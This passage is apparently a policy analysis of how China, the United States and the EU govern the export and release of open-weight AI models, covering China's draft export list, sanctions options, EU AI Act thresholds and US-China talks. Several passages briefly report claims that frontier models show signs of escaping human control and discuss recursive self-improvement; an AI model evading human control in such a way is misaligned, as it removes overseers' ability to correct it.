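| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Publishes a restricted model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |
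| Exports a model trained on core data | Banned |

The spokesperson's explanation does not make the automatic licence conditional on a safety test. The draft mainly covers technology leaving China, and it does not apply at all to a criminal abroad who rents a Chinese model through its API.

The registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register before it exports any of the proposed technologies, and it decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong exchange that its registration covered both recent models and ones it expected to release (Yicai, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026).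 The ministry can therefore learn about an open release before it happens.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a model well over the size limit, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the new system did not stop it. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow of models but isn't doing so. That seems right, because the ministries say they will adjust the list as technology changes, so they could withdraw the automatic licence from the next generation of models without a new law.

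Two of the draft's entries on hacking could matter sooner. One bans the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the other restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry worries about systems that write and modify malicious software on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. Z.ai sells GLM-5.3 as a general model, but it can also find flaws and build exploits. If officials decided that such a model fell under the ban, Z.ai presumably couldn't publish GLM-5.3's successor, because an automatic licence applies only to restricted technology. They might equally decide that the ban covers only purpose-built attack tools.

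The data rules may be hard to apply to a self-trained model. Suppose GLM-5.4 was trained on important data and then wrote much of the training text for GLM-6.0. Officials would have to decide whether GLM-6.0 was also "trained on" that data, and Z.ai would need good records of which model wrote which text.

### Plans for wider regulation

China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. They require providers to control what their models write and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. They contain much less about companies that only upload weights for programmers. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but aimed at protecting the Party's control of information.

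The state's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses open models more directly, but it is guidance, not law. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version lists open models as a source of risk because a fault in one can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can retrain them. It also recommends grading AI risks. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open weights. Such a system could exempt small models and require tests or a delay for the largest.

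China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Publication is part of that life cycle, so the standards could apply to model weights, but the agency did not say in the announcement that they would.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay isn't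 a regulation, but it gives officials who take it seriously a reason to examine Z.ai's GLM-6.0 before its release. Z.ai describes its plan for that model as recursive self-improvement, the process usually expected to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Why officials have not stopped a release

Webster notes that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by law or by other means, and didn't. Webster infers that officials must have found the risks acceptable, given what the country gained. The companies had their own commercial reasons, but Webster thinks Beijing also likes having Chinese technology in use around the world and seeing cheap models undercut the American companies that benefit from chip controls.

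Webster doubts that the Chinese government will act when open models start to help dissidents, as people often guess it will. Reaching large numbers of people in China requires using platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write, whichever model they use. A dissident could in theory run a large model privately, but few could afford the hardware.

Webster thinks hacking is a more likely reason for a ban, but he doesn't expect any particular test score to trigger one. An attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. The American government already has better models than anything Chinese companies publish, so an open release doesn't give it much. Beijing has to judge whether some other group has everything it needs to attack China except a stronger open model. Officials also have to consider blame, because a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage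 the country's reputation as the pandemic did.

Webster asked on 17 August what Beijing would do if an open release became as capable as Mythos. Eleven days later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Beijing did not stop the release. The October draft, which has entries on malicious code and software flaws, followed within two months. This fits Webster's expectation that officials would act later and less drastically than many foreigners predict, although the July talks show that officials were already working on controls before GLM-5.3 existed.

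Biological risk could also change Chinese officials' minds, particularly if somebody showed in a laboratory that a model could help create a new pathogen. Even then, Beijing could order companies to filter their training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases. Webster leaves open whether those measures would be enough. The experiments on published models suggest that stronger refusals would not be enough, so an order requiring them might satisfy officials without making the models much safer.

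Webster's last explanation is that Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. If a new kind of danger appears, American laboratories will probably encounter it first, and Beijing will have time to block the next Chinese release. This is less reassuring for self-trained models. American companies keep their best models and much of their evidence about AI research private, so Beijing may not learn what they find. And a fault caused by Z.ai's own verifiers would not appear in an American model.

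The article in Lawfare is more confident that Chinese regulators will eventually restrict very capable models, because their use in hacking will embarrass the Party. Webster is wary of such predictions and compares them to decades of American scholarship about when China would become a democracy. His warning is fair, but since he wrote, the government has at least created a procedure through which it could say no.

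### American policy on American models

In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. The agency answered in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became serious enough. It judged open models by their marginal risk, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed that year.

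Biden's last AI export rule, from January 2025, followed the same approach. It would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The Chinese account that explained the October draft contrasts China's approach with this rule, yet one of the draft's limits is also 10²⁶ calculations.

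The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by telling agencies to encourage open models, partly so that foreign companies would build on American ones. A developer in America still needs no federal permission to publish weights. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, but its law doesn't forbid a release. The freedom to publish could end quickly, because the Commerce Department can act without new legislation, as it did when it imposed controls on Anthropic in June. The legal scholar Cremean argues in *AI Export Controls* (2026) that the 2018 export-control statute covers commercial AI, but that open-source software complicates its use.

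The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would protect them from penalties for cooperating against security threats such as the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would require any laboratory that claimed this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

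Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that programmers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. A schedule would address that, and the evaluation would come before publication, when a bad result could still stop the release. But the laboratories fear that rivals will use published weights to copy their models, so they may decide that the protection isn't worth the risk. The proposal also couldn't prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-6.0, and at most would give people a reason to download a different model.

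Others worry that Washington will restrict its own developers. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, because many people in many countries already improve and adapt open models. This is a good argument against a ban that applies only in America, but it doesn't show that testing models before release would be a mistake.

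### What Washington can do about Chinese models

American politicians have several ways to act against models that Chinese companies have already published. One proposal would make companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to a second Lawfare article. Semafor reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate.

If the Treasury sanctioned Z.ai, the sanctions would work best on companies that do business with it. Amazon, which offers GLM-5.3 and shares the revenue with Z.ai, would have to stop offering the model. Hugging Face, an American company, might have to take down Z.ai's pages. It is less clear how sanctions would affect a bank that had already downloaded GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, because the bank pays Z.ai nothing and needs nothing more from it. The government could use other powers to forbid the bank to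 run the model, as it can ban foreign equipment from telephone networks, but enforcing the ban would require inspectors to find a file on a private computer. A start-up in Jakarta could ignore both the sanctions and the ban.

American law gives published information some protection. The export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone may obtain freely. The main sanctions statute also stops the president from blocking trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. It is unclear whether that category includes model weights, and a company that challenged a ban might win.

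No law could remove the existing copies, however the courts answered that question. Even if everyone in America obeyed a court order, copies would remain in other countries, and people could upload the files again from there. A recall of dangerous cars is easier to enforce because owners have to register their cars with the state and drive them on public roads.

Rules for hosts could still help, since most people can use the largest models only through a host. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks calls it untenable that nobody is responsible for harm from hosted open models, but accepts that the most sophisticated attackers would move to hosts outside American reach. Strict rules might also push honest developers to those hosts. Holding hosts liable therefore seems more useful against ordinary crime than against the well-equipped attackers whom critics of open weights fear most.

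Some of the alarm about Chinese models concerns a different risk, that customers' data will end up in China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that this depends on who owns and operates the server. That is a reasonable answer on privacy, but it doesn't address misuse, because attackers can run the models on their own servers.

### Where the European exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign developers that give their models away. Most developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets people freely use, change and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights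 with information on the model's design and use.

An open-weight model doesn't automatically qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit the number of users or require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. GLM-5.2 meets the licence condition because it uses the MIT licence. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

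The exemption does not apply at all to a model with "systemic risk", meaning abilities strong enough that their effects could spread across the European market. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the number in the Chinese draft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

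GLM-5's pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly two-thirds of the European threshold. This estimate assumes six calculations per active parameter for each token, and the model uses about 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. A successor with about 60 billion active parameters would just pass the threshold with the same amount of text. Kimi K3, at an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, is already above it.

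Self-training brings a model closer to the threshold. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, as well as for pre-training. Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter. If GLM-5 wrote 10 trillion tokens of training text for a successor, that would add 8 × 10²³ calculations to the successor's total, or 12% of GLM-5's own pre-training. Discarded drafts and the agents that test them might add more. Z.ai will therefore find it hard to keep GLM-6.0 under the threshold if the model is as large as the company suggests.

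Above the threshold, a developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights afterwards, but the duties to reduce risks and report incidents are much harder to carry out once anyone can alter the model and run it in private. The preamble says that early notice is especially important for open releases because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

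A company that signs the Act's voluntary code of practice must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or deletes them, and needn't follow the code's security rules for a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. Each strong open release therefore reduces what the code requires of other developers. No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) found gaps in how the Act and a draft of the code handle hacking with open models.

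Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Z.ai could obey such an order by closing its European service and taking down the download page. The prospect of a fine might persuade Z.ai to test GLM-6.0 properly before release. It might also persuade the company to exclude Europe from its licence, but Europeans could still download the model elsewhere.

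### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi and President Trump met in the United States in late September 2026. Just before the meeting, Hall wrote that he expected AI safety to come up. He described the spread of Chinese open models as a problem for both presidents, because many American safeguards rely on the developer keeping control. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. It also reports an existing agreement to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons.

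The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

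Neither government has announced an agreement that covers open weights. Their promises about weapons concern what they do with their own forces. The term "human control" could in principle cover the release of a model that might escape such control, but neither government has said that it does. It would not rule out criminal use of a downloaded model if a person were directing it.

The incident channel is the only result that could help with an open model fairly soon. If attackers used GLM-5.3 against American hospitals, officials in Washington could tell Beijing which of the model's abilities mattered, and Beijing could ask Z.ai to delay its next release until the company had dealt with them.

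The Lawfare article that predicts China will regulate its models recommends that Washington encourage this now and help shape the rules. As a modest first step, each country's testing institute could examine the other's models before publication, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3 through its paid service. This would be easier to arrange if the US Treasury weren't threatening sanctions against the same Chinese companies. Chinese officials could easily take an American request to hold back GLM-6.0 as an attempt to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, and Americans who remember how Beijing uses export controls may be just as suspicious of a Chinese offer to hold it back.
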